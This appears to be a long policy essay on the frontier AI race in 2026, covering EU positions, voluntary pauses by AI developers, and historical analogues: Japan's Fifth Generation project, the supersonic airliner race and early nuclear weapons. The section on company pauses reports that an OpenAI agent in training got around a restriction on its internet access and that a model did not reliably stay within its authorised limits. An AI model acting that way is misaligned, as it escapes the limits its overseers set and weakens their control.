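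Von der Leyen also called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks. She promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing and verification, a pledge that Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) highlights. She said the chief executives of AI companies were telling Europe that it was time to slow down on self-improving models. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that the speech copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. Within four days, the EU had adopted a company's proposal as policy, at least in words. It was imitating a company rather than a rival government, and the imitation favoured caution.

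It is less clear what Europe would do if the laboratories didn't slow down. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said Brussels lacked "clear red lines" and had no answer for what to do if nobody can show that a system remains under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had helped weaken digital rules. Vranken's criticism is fair for the duties on high-risk systems, which the EU had just postponed, but the duties for frontier models had gone ahead on time.

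In October the French developer Mistral and the German translation company DeepL objected to her position. Both have a commercial interest in public support for European models. They could also cite the American order of June, which showed how quickly a foreign government can cut off access.

By 30 November von der Leyen sounded much closer to them. A Europe that relied on foreign AI would progress only "at the mercy of others", she said in Brussels, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. She called access to the most advanced models a question of geopolitical power. She was presenting a plan by Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special envoy for industrial AI, who proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030. That summer, the scenario *Europe 2031* had called for the same share of AI computing power.

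It is unclear whether she had reversed course by November. She conceded that Europe might have fallen behind on frontier models and said "we need to speed up here", but the newspaper left out some words between those two statements, so "here" may not refer to frontier models. Her next sentence was about getting European innovations into hospitals, factories and farms within months, the same emphasis on use as in September.

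The spending programme is better evidence, and it hadn't changed direction. The EU had opened the bidding for gigafactories in July, before either speech. Von der Leyen cited them in September as something Europe had already done, and in November as places where companies could train advanced models. She seems to have held both aims throughout and stressed whichever suited the occasion. The objections from Mistral and DeepL may have influenced her choice of words, but the programme didn't require her to change her mind.

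The two aims still conflict, because if Europe gets most of its value from models developed elsewhere, it has the dependence she warned against in November.

Wanting American laboratories to slow down while Europe speeds up is fairly consistent, because a latecomer benefits when the leaders wait. Europe could therefore support pacing and give up little. This gives Washington a reason to discount European calls for restraint, just as Europeans would have reason to discount such calls from a country even further behind.

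### What happened when companies slowed down alone

The companies' own announcements, and a *Wall Street Journal* report on OpenAI's shelved release, give this sequence for 2026:

| When | Developer | What it held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | The large run restarted on 28 August; GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
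| August | Anthropic | External cyber tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |
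| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Anthropic plans to start training in January, or later if safety work lags |

Companies can therefore slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. But most of these cases are weak evidence against the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, because they followed an incident or a worrying test. OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, and GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A company that can't control its agents has good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do, since the next breach could bring lawsuits or a government order.

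Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

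Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. If three months separate Anthropic from its nearest American competitor, it is almost half of that gap. The delay therefore puts Anthropic at greater risk of losing ground to OpenAI and Google than to any Chinese company, although politicians who reject a slowdown talk mostly about China.

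Investors were another source of pressure, since Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. The Straits Times sees that pressure in the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended for everyone. This is probably the clearest sign of competition weakening a safety measure in the whole dispute: the same person named the precaution he thought right and then adopted a much shorter version while his rivals were free to ignore it. (Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors didn't obviously punish the delay, but one morning's trading can't settle much.)

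A competitor's pause did not lead Google or Anthropic to stop releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause. The companies may not have been taking advantage of a rival's pause, since they must have planned these releases well in advance, and Google's came before Anthropic announced its delay. OpenAI later said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

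The promise to admit outside evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI within a day. Keeping it means giving up some privacy and staff time, but it doesn't make a developer fall behind in the race. Pauses in training didn't spread the same way. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. Anthropic could make its own next model safer by waiting until January, but it had no way to make other developers wait too. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay with a proposal for shared limits, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warns that it will be hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on any method.

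## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western responses, 1981–1992

In October 1981 Japan announced a plan for a new kind of computer, and by early 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had all approved large computing programmes of their own. This AI race is over, so we can compare what officials feared with what their rivals built, which is not yet possible for the dispute of 2026. Historians have also had time to find the papers and question the people involved.

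### Japan's plan for computers that reason

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo. It called the new machines the "fifth generation" because they would follow four earlier generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with many thousands of components. People would talk to the new machines in ordinary language, and the machines would translate texts and draw conclusions from stored knowledge. MITI hoped they would make small firms more productive, save energy and help the country cope with an ageing population.

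The design relied on logic programming, in which the programmer gives the computer facts and rules and lets it work out what follows, instead of listing the steps it must carry out. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a father's mother is a grandmother, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. A hard question may take millions of such inferences. Many of them don't depend on one another, so MITI's planners wanted about a thousand processors to work on them in parallel. Their target was 100 million to a billion inferences a second, compared with about 10,000 for a good machine of the time.

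The project began in April 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. Japan's computer makers lent most of them. The project was itself partly a response to IBM, which those companies had followed for years, and MITI wanted them to lead. It also borrowed from abroad, since Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, came from Marseille and drew on work in Edinburgh.

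### The alarm in the United States

Japan's recent record gave American officials reason to take the plan seriously. Japanese companies had taken much of the American market for cars and televisions, and were doing the same with memory chips after MITI organised joint chip research in the late 1970s.

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. It argued that Japan was about to dominate AI, as it had other technologies that Americans had invented. Feigenbaum had visited the Japanese project and was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of if-then rules. He told a committee of Congress that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He also had something to gain, as the Pentagon had long paid for his research, and two companies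 he had helped found, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won contracts in the American programme.

Companies responded first. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces the start of the companies' joint effort partly to Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory. When he learned of the Japanese plan, he said, "I got on the horn and started screaming." William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Orlando early in 1982. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in January 1983, and it opened that September with nineteen member companies. Researchers from competing firms worked together at MCC on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design. The members spent about $300 million over eight years. Many wanted no government money because they expected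 it to bring red tape.

IBM and AT&T stayed out, apparently because they feared another antitrust case. In 1984 Congress reduced the damages companies could owe if their joint research broke antitrust law. By 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered under the new rules. Fear of Japan helped to loosen antitrust law, though that law protected competition rather than safety.

The government's response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky research that might help the American military. In *Strategic Computing* (October 1983), the plan for what became known as the Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA asked for $50 million in the first year and about $600 million over five years. The initiative eventually cost about $1 billion over a decade, on top of DARPA's existing spending on computers.

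The plan's opening chapters justify it on military grounds. They say that computers help American forces hold out against larger ones, but that existing computers can't adapt when an enemy does something unexpected. One example is a radar that was supposed to track aircraft automatically. When four planes approached together and suddenly split up, the radar aimed at the point between them and lost all four. Programmers needed several days to fix it. DARPA proposed to develop more adaptable machines through three projects, one for each military service: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

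### Britain and the European Community

Britain's response followed the Japanese announcement most directly. A government delegation of officials, academics and businesspeople attended the Tokyo conference, partly to find out whether Britain could join the project. Afterwards, the government asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to plan a national programme. The committee reported in 1982, and ministers approved the Alvey Programme the following spring. It was to cost £350 million over five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. This was an unusually large sum for Margaret Thatcher's government, which disliked industrial subsidies.

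Britain's Alvey programme paid for research on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems, and ways for people to communicate with computers. British researchers had wanted money for much of this before Japan announced its plan. University AI had been short of funds since a critical official report in 1973, and a research council had supported work on computers with many processors since 1977. The Japanese plan probably explains why the government acted in 1983 and spent so much, but it only partly explains which research the government funded.

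Planning for the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT) began before the Fifth Generation project existed. In November 1979, almost two years before the Tokyo conference, the European Commission sent national leaders a paper calling for a common response to new information technologies. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, had also begun talks with the heads of twelve large electronics companies about joint research. Their main worry was that IBM and other foreign firms were taking over Europe's market. They also feared Japanese competition in chips and electronics.

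National governments approved a small pilot phase in December 1982 and the main programme in February 1984. The first full phase had a budget of 1.5 billion ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro), half from the Community and half from the participating companies and universities. The Japanese announcement may have made reluctant governments more willing to pay, but it can't have started the programme, because planning was already under way. Similarly, most of the EU's 2025 AI plan came from earlier policy.

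A few smaller institutes resembled ICOT more closely than ESPRIT or Alvey did. Sweden founded one in 1985 with backing from the telephone manufacturer Ericsson, and it became known for its version of Prolog. This kind of copying looks more like emulation than fear, since a country of eight million people wasn't going to compete with Japan in the world computer market but could still learn from an interesting idea.

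### A rival that helped to sell an existing plan

The American case is the best documented, because Roland and Shiman interviewed the officials and collected internal drafts. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support and never gave them full access to its files. They show that the person who conceived Strategic Computing already wanted most of the program before Japan announced anything.

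Robert Kahn, one of the designers of the internet, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979. Congress and earlier directors had held down its budget during the 1970s, and he had won back some of the lost money by 1981. He believed that American universities had more good researchers than anyone was paying for, and he wanted to increase their funding and move their results into industry. He also thought that advances in chips, parallel computers and AI were ready to use. The Japanese announcement gave him another argument for these plans.

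In his first full proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified the programme by competition with Japan and asked for up to $730 million over six years. The May 1983 draft gave the Soviet Union, rather than Japan, as the reason for acting, though it still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". Kahn's technical goals barely depended on which country was the threat. The draft did borrow one goal from the Japanese, a target for logic machines of 100 million inferences a second by 1990, which was the lower end of MITI's target.

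Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the plan. Both men visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper told Roland and Shiman that he nevertheless used Japan "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said, and he admitted that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. He said this about a decade later, when the Japanese project was known to have disappointed, so he may have exaggerated how early he saw through it. But the drafts fit his account, because DARPA dropped Japan as the main reason within eight months, which it would hardly have done if it had truly feared Japan.

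Congress was easy to persuade. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He reminded Cooper of what had happened to the car industry and urged DARPA to spend much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the budget that December.

Even without Japan's project, the United States would probably have had a larger computing programme by the mid-1980s, because Kahn wanted one and Reagan was raising military spending sharply. It is doubtful whether the programme would have reached $1 billion. Public speeches alone are a poor guide to its cause, because each audience heard a different case for it. Members of Congress heard about Japan, generals heard about the battlefield, and computer scientists heard mainly about new money for their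 research.

### What the programmes left behind

By the final conference in June 1992, ICOT had built several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and had written an operating system and applications in its own logic language. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the great gains from parallel processing. Bibel was a logic and AI specialist who knew the researchers, so his praise is good evidence that the science was sound but little evidence of whether anyone wanted the computers.

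Hardly anyone adopted the Fifth Generation machines. They used processors designed for logic programs, and ordinary processors overtook them. If a special machine ran such programs five times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary machines doubled in speed every two years, the advantage would be gone in less than five years. By then the makers of ordinary processors would have sold millions and could pay for the next design, while the special machine would have a few hundred users at most. Better software also made logic programs run faster on standard workstations. Few programmers outside the project had learned ICOT's language, so little software would have been lost if the machines disappeared.

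The project didn't meet its more ambitious goals either. ICOT had concentrated on languages and methods for logic programming, and computers that could converse freely or translate reliably were no closer. MITI made the software free to anyone and funded a smaller follow-on project that ended in March 1995.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject the criticism that the project failed commercially. They argue that it was meant to fund basic research that would benefit the whole world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. There is reason to doubt this, since the argument conveniently excuses a commercial failure and MITI's job was to promote industry. But the project did publish its work and invite foreign researchers from the start. If Nakamura and Shibuya are even partly right, Western governments mistook a research project for an economic attack.

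Strategic Computing fell short in a similar way, never producing the general machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. It had also bought specialized computers for AI programs just as researchers were turning to ordinary workstations. Around 1990, DARPA quietly redirected the effort towards fast scientific computing.

Parts of Strategic Computing worked well. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, the navy got two useful planning systems, and many designers trained through a service that made experimental chips for universities. Roland and Shiman report a claim that one program for planning military transport was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI in the initiative. They also say that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew in these years. They give Strategic Computing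 only part of the credit, since many other programmes and companies contributed and Japan had chosen a poor approach.

MCC never became the counterweight to Japan that its founders had imagined, and it closed in 2000. One of its longest-lived projects, Cyc, was an attempt to write down common sense as logical rules, and it became a separate company.

In Britain, the official evaluation of Alvey in 1991 found good research and new habits of cooperation between universities and companies, but no recovery of the computer industry. A year earlier, Japan's Fujitsu had bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and one of the firms Alvey was supposed to strengthen. ESPRIT continued until 1998 but didn't give Europe a computer industry to match America's or Japan's. Its way of sharing costs among companies and universities from several countries became the usual form of European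 research programmes.

### The warnings about Strategic Computing

The main safety objections came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of an electronic discussion group at a Xerox laboratory in California. Its members worried about computers in nuclear weapons systems. When Strategic Computing appeared, they argued that its military projects would determine the research's purpose, and that even people working on chips or theories of reasoning would be helping to build "killer robots". CPSR expected the army to put a gun on the self-driving vehicle, which was officially for reconnaissance, and asked who would program it to distinguish soldiers from children.

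They also doubted that such machines would work. Severo Ornstein, a founder of the group, said that AI had been "full of false promises and hype". He and the AI researcher Terry Winograd warned that computers were too unpredictable to control nuclear weapons. An error in a missile-defence program might start a war without anyone deciding to.

These fears had some basis in the plan itself. DARPA wrote of autonomous vehicles capable of "far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions", and expected that missile defence would have to rely almost completely on automated systems because there would be so little time to react. Reagan had announced his missile-defence programme, nicknamed Star Wars, in March 1983, and many critics thought Strategic Computing was a way to hide part of that programme's cost.

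In a Senate hearing on missile defence, Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden pressed Cooper on whether a president would have time to decide before the system fired. Cooper called the question hypothetical and lost his temper. Biden told him he didn't want a man like Cooper in charge of the programme.

The campaign had little visible effect on Strategic Computing. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's opposition improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon, presumably because the weapons the critics described appealed to officers. A separate office took over DARPA's missile-defence research, which Cooper privately thought wouldn't work. Roland and Shiman found no evidence that Strategic Computing had been a cover for that research. CPSR gradually moved on to other issues.

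The programme produced no autonomous weapons, mainly because the technology failed. The self-driving vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, but no program could reliably interpret the ground ahead from its camera images. Ornstein was right that the technology was overhyped, which is largely why his group's other warning was never tested.

The need to win funding, more than rivalry with Japan, pushed a general research plan towards autonomous weapons. Kahn's proposal of September 1982, the one that relied most on the Japanese threat, left specific military uses mostly for later. Cooper wanted them at the centre because members of Congress had told him that a request for $600 or $700 million needed a clear payoff, and because he needed the support of the armed services. Rivalry with Japan contributed by making so large a request seem possible.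 The programme hardly got beyond prototypes, so it had little need for safety tests or safeguards, and there is no sign that anyone cut either to beat the Japanese.

### The cost of a threat that never arrived

Several blocs can respond to the same threat without it ever materialising, as the United States had done with the missile gap around 1960. At the exchange rates of the time, Strategic Computing, MCC, Alvey and the first full phase of ESPRIT together cost about $3 billion, roughly seven times as much as the Japanese project. The comparison is inexact because the Western sum includes company money and ESPRIT would have existed anyway. Japan did become a formidable competitor in the 1980s, but in memory chips, which its companies made with conventional methods.

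Few of the people who could have corrected the error had a reason to. Cooper and Kahn had seen the Japanese project and thought it weak, but fear of it helped them get money for research they believed in. Professors who warned about Japan ran laboratories that would benefit from the funding. A member of Congress who voted against the money risked being blamed if Japan succeeded, and would get little credit if it failed. Congress's auditors noticed in 1993 that DARPA had changed the programme's direction, but Congress never asked what had become of the original goals.

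Japan, America and Europe had also overlooked the importance of personal computers. IBM introduced its personal computer in August 1981, two months before the Tokyo conference, but most computer scientists, including those around DARPA, considered such machines unworthy of their attention. Companies competing to sell personal computers soon spent far more on research than any of these government programmes, and much of that money went into the cheap, ordinary processors that made the specialised ones obsolete.

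## The supersonic airliner race, 1962–1978

Twenty years before Japan's computer project, an Anglo-French, an American and a Soviet programme each set out to build a supersonic airliner. The European and Soviet aircraft both carried passengers, so we can compare how carefully the rivals tested them. The United States abandoned its programme halfway, which shows what a country can lose by withdrawing from a race.

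### Which government reacted to which

In March 1959 a British committee of officials and manufacturers recommended a supersonic airliner that could cross the Atlantic. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) shows from Cabinet papers that ministers approved further design work in July 1960, hoping to win American collaboration. The Americans wanted a faster aircraft made of steel and put off every British approach, so Britain turned to France. On 29 November 1962 the two governments signed a treaty to develop and build Concorde, sharing the work and the cost equally.

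That month R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported that if Britain stayed out while America and perhaps Russia and France went ahead, it could mean "contracting out of the large passenger aircraft business". He also warned that American industry might replace Concorde with something better, and a Treasury minister doubted that Concorde would ever pay. Britain also had a diplomatic motive, since it wanted to join the Common Market and France could veto its membership.

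The US Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) had sponsored supersonic research since 1960, and its head, Najeeb Halaby, was already lobbying for an American supersonic airliner in 1961. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes how Concorde then became his main argument. In November 1962 Halaby warned President Kennedy that Concorde could eliminate over 50,000 American jobs and that a president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft.

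Pan American's plan to buy Concordes probably helped Kennedy decide to start an American programme, but the airline's public announcement affected at most the timing. Pan American, the leading American airline, announced an order for six Concordes on 4 June 1963, and Kennedy announced the programme the next day. *Time* reported that his announcement wasn't in the text of the speech issued the day before. But Vice-President Johnson had already recommended going ahead, and according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, Halaby had urged the airline to wait until Kennedy had spoken.

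Kennedy said publicly that "competition from across the Atlantic" had spurred him, and privately promised to beat "that bastard de Gaulle", the French president. His public and private reasons match, so they are better evidence of rivalry than most speeches about AI. Horwitch thinks the Americans had also helped create their rival, because their refusal to collaborate pushed Britain and France together.

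The Soviet government ordered its own aircraft, the Tu-144, on 16 July 1963, six weeks after Kennedy's speech, according to KAI's *A Long Journey into the Sky*, a history from a Kazan university that owns one. Neither the speech nor the Concorde treaty can have started the work, because the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the American project dates Soviet design work to the late 1950s. Concorde did affect the schedule. FlightGlobal reports that the government told the Tupolev design bureau to fly first, despite Concorde's head start.

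Speed would have been useful on the Soviet Union's long routes to Siberia. But Tupolev later pointed out on its website, in a passage that KAI quotes, that the country had no rich business travellers to pay for it. The company concluded that the programme had largely been a matter of national prestige.

### The Soviet rush and two crashes

To save time, Tupolev brought in more than 1,000 specialists from other aircraft programmes. The Tu-144 took off on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. The early flight gave the Soviet Union a propaganda victory but little technical advantage, because the production aircraft had a redesigned wing and a different engine layout. The first production engines burned so much fuel that the aircraft could fly only about half its intended range.

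On 3 June 1973 a production Tu-144 was performing at the Paris Air Show, where Concorde was also on display. The Tu-144 climbed steeply, dived and broke apart as the crew tried to recover. The crash killed all six people on board and eight in the town below.

FlightGlobal's sources at Tupolev blame a French Mirage fighter for the crash, saying its crew was taking photographs and the Soviet pilots swerved to avoid it. An official statement said there had been no real risk of collision but that the Mirage had probably surprised the pilot. Other accounts say the Soviet crew had orders to outdo Concorde and tried manoeuvres they hadn't rehearsed, without the automatic system that would have protected the wing. Iosif Fridlyander, a Soviet specialist in aircraft alloys, thought the design tolerated too many defects in the metal. Howard Moon, who wrote a history of the Tu-144, argued that both governments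 had an interest in clearing the design, since France wanted permission to fly Concorde over Soviet territory.

The explanations are compatible, because a sudden manoeuvre would be more dangerous in a weak aircraft. If the crew was trying to outdo Concorde, rivalry contributed directly to their deaths, but a reckless air display is weak evidence of how Tupolev tested its aircraft. Fridlyander's explanation is more relevant here. In 1976, five years after the redesigned aircraft first flew, an airframe in a Soviet laboratory cracked at 70 percent of the design flight load, so earlier ground tests might have prevented the disaster. Tupolev later strengthened the structure.

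Passenger service began on 1 November 1977, three days after the aircraft received its airworthiness certificate and just before the sixtieth anniversary of the revolution. The aircraft flew once a week between Moscow and Alma-Ata, with at most 80 passengers. Before each departure, the chief designer and two deputy ministers came to the airport to decide whether it could fly. Aleksandr Larin, one of the pilots, recalled a flight in January 1978 on which seven or eight systems had failed before take-off. The officials let it leave because foreign journalists were on board. By the end of the flight, more than 20 systems had failed, and the crew had to use a passenger's pillow to muffle a siren they couldn't switch off.

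On 23 May 1978 a newer version caught fire on a test flight after a fuel leak. Its pilots landed it in a field, but two flight engineers died. Aeroflot, the state airline, ended passenger service about a week later, after 55 flights and 3,284 passengers by KAI's count. (FlightGlobal gives 50 return services and 3,200 passengers.)

The fire may have triggered the decision to stop without being the main reason for it. The aircraft that burned had different engines from those in passenger service, and Aeroflot had been losing enthusiasm for years. Alexander Pukhov, one of the designers, said in The Moscow Times' *The Tu-144* that engineers quickly solved the technical problems and that the programme would have continued if the government and Aeroflot had wanted it. Freight flights resumed in 1979, and the government cancelled the programme in 1983.

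### How much certification explains

Concorde's makers had hoped to fly it in February 1968 but postponed the flight until March 1969. They used some of that time to test components more thoroughly, though Horwitch also mentions strikes and changes of management. Concorde then spent almost seven years in testing and development before carrying paying passengers.

| | Concorde | Tu-144 |
|---|---|---|
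| First flight | 2 March 1969 | 31 December 1968 |
| Test flying before passenger service | about 5,300 hours | about 2,340 hours |
| First passenger service | 21 January 1976 | 1 November 1977 |
| Passengers carried | about 2.5 million in 27 years | 3,284 in seven months |

The flight-test hours for Concorde are the usual published figure, and those for the Tu-144 combine its official acceptance tests with later trials in service. The Tu-144 had fewer hours of flight testing than Concorde even though it took longer to enter passenger service, so development time alone is a poor measure of how carefully an aircraft was tested.

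Concorde had to satisfy authorities other than its builders. *Progress Towards Certification with Concorde* (1971) reports that staff of Britain's Air Registration Board had worked on supersonic airliner safety since 1956. The board set up a special committee early in 1960, well before the treaty, and the committee's work led to joint Anglo-French standards. Manufacturers therefore knew early what they would have to prove. By contrast, the Tu-144's certificate was the first of its kind in the Soviet Union, according to KAI.

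The two programmes also differed in ways other than certification. Tupolev was designing bombers and other airliners at the same time, and its engines were less efficient. It also couldn't buy the British electronic engine controls that Concorde used, because they had military uses. Pukhov once said that the aircraft was ten or even fifteen years ahead of what the country could do. A strict regulator could have kept passengers off the aircraft until it was ready, but couldn't have supplied better engines or metal. Weak certification therefore better explains why people flew on an unreliable aircraft than why it was unreliable.

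Certification did not protect against everything. In 1979 a tyre burst punctured a Concorde's tanks, without casualties. In 2000 a Concorde crashed after a burst tyre led to a ruptured fuel tank, killing 113 people. The makers also long neglected people on the ground. Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, said in 1966 that they had "sort of shut their eyes" to the sonic boom, the explosive noise heard along a supersonic aircraft's whole route.

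### How the United States withdrew

American officials saw the danger of hurrying. Before Kennedy's announcement, the State Department had advised against shortening the schedule just to "win". George Kennan, the ambassador to Yugoslavia, didn't want the United States to compete for "spectacular but unnecessary material successes". In December 1963 two advisers Kennedy had appointed, Eugene Black and Stanley de J. Osborne, called it dangerous to tie the schedule to Concorde's. They thought a better aircraft could arrive two or three years later and still win most of the market.

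Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, took the same view when he led the committee overseeing the project. In 1966 he told the FAA to report any case in which the Americans were "doing something differently than they would do it if there were no Concorde". The FAA, which ran the programme, kept presenting Concorde as a serious threat, while the CIA described Concorde's delays and rising costs. Horwitch concludes that the foreign threat never sped up the American programme but helped to keep it going.

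In January 1966 Stephen Enke, an economist working for McNamara, visited London and Paris to explore delaying Concorde and the American airliner in proportion. He described the British as fatalistic about their losses and the French as committed for reasons of pride. Someone leaked his talks to the British press, to the FAA's dismay, and no agreement followed. Britain had wanted to cancel Concorde in October 1964, but France refused, and their treaty had no withdrawal clause, which made it harder for Britain to stop.

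Kennedy had listed three possible grounds for ending the American project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and an intolerable sonic boom. By 1969 all three applied, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), an online copy of a chapter from a 1974 book. Boeing had abandoned its movable wing because the machinery was too heavy. The planned aircraft's weight had risen from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and its expected boom had grown too. The FAA had also chosen a louder engine to save weight. One official summed up the policy as "all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom". The project stopped trying to limit the boom mainly to compete with ordinary jets, so rivalry with Concorde was at most an indirect cause.

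In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months, and more than 15,000 people complained. William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard-MIT physics laboratory, helped found a protest group in 1967 and sent newspapers maps of the areas that would hear the booms. Two official reviews in 1969 were highly unfavourable, and one recommended that President Nixon end the contracts. Nixon continued the programme anyway, saying he wanted the United States to lead the world in air transport.

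Nixon's decision moved the argument to Congress, where opponents attacked the cost, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. Defenders predicted that cancelling the program would eliminate jobs, worsen the trade balance and end American leadership in aviation. Both chambers voted against further funding in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

Boeing laid off thousands of workers in a city that had already lost far more jobs to falling orders for ordinary airliners. But the predicted European triumph never came. Pan American cancelled its Concorde options in 1973, which Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* linked to doubts about whether the technology had become too expensive. The oil crisis later that year made an aircraft that used so much fuel even harder to sell. *Concorde's first British test flight* (2019) puts the final cost at over £1.3 billion,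 against an original estimate of £70 million, a difference partly due to inflation, and only British Airways and Air France bought it.

American companies kept selling most of the world's large airliners through the 1970s. The strong European competitor that eventually emerged was Airbus, which built subsonic aircraft. Congress had some luck, however. American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST* argues that errors such as choosing Boeing's design over Lockheed's more conservative one saved the country from a commercial disaster. A simpler aircraft might have been too far along to cancel by 1971.

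### Why airliners are an easier case

Countries lost little by withdrawing because supersonic travel turned out to be a luxury they could do without. Nobody thought a French lead in airliners would leave the United States unable to defend itself, either. If advanced AI is more like jet engines than like Concorde, countries that withdraw would lose much more. Europe faces that uncertainty as it debates whether to leave the frontier contest to others.

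The airlines also protected themselves. They employed engineers and economists who could work out the cost per seat, and each aircraft was so expensive that a few airlines could ruin a programme by refusing to buy. By contrast, millions of people can start using an AI model in a week, and few of them could judge its safety.

When an aircraft breaks up, the harm is limited to the area around the crash, and designers and regulators can learn from the wreckage and witnesses before the next flight. A flaw in an AI model may go unnoticed for months, or affect every user at once. Britain's regulators had also certified ordinary airliners since the 1930s and knew how to test whether a wing was strong enough. AI evaluators have no comparably settled test for whether a model will stay under human control, so even if a law required certification tomorrow, they would still have to work out what a developer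 must prove.

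## The nuclear arms race and weapon safety

Governments in the nuclear arms race, unlike those that backed supersonic airliners, believed that coming second could mean defeat or destruction. Some Americans now have a similar fear about AI. The United States twice rushed to overtake a rival that was actually behind it. The arms race also led to serious accidents, and later to safety measures that both sides accepted while they were still enemies.

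### The fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The US government moved slowly until 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb could be ready in time for use in the war. The full-scale American effort, the Manhattan Project, began in 1942.

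In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His armaments minister and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans didn't learn this until November 1944, when Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans didn't even have a working reactor.

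The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany no longer seemed to be building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason at the end of 1944, but hardly anyone followed him. By then the bomb might help to end the war with Japan, and some officials also had the Soviet Union in mind. Fear of Germany therefore better explains why the project started than why it continued. Without that fear, Washington would probably have waited to start it, since by Belfield and Ruhl's figures the project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, and nobody yet knew whether the weapon would work.

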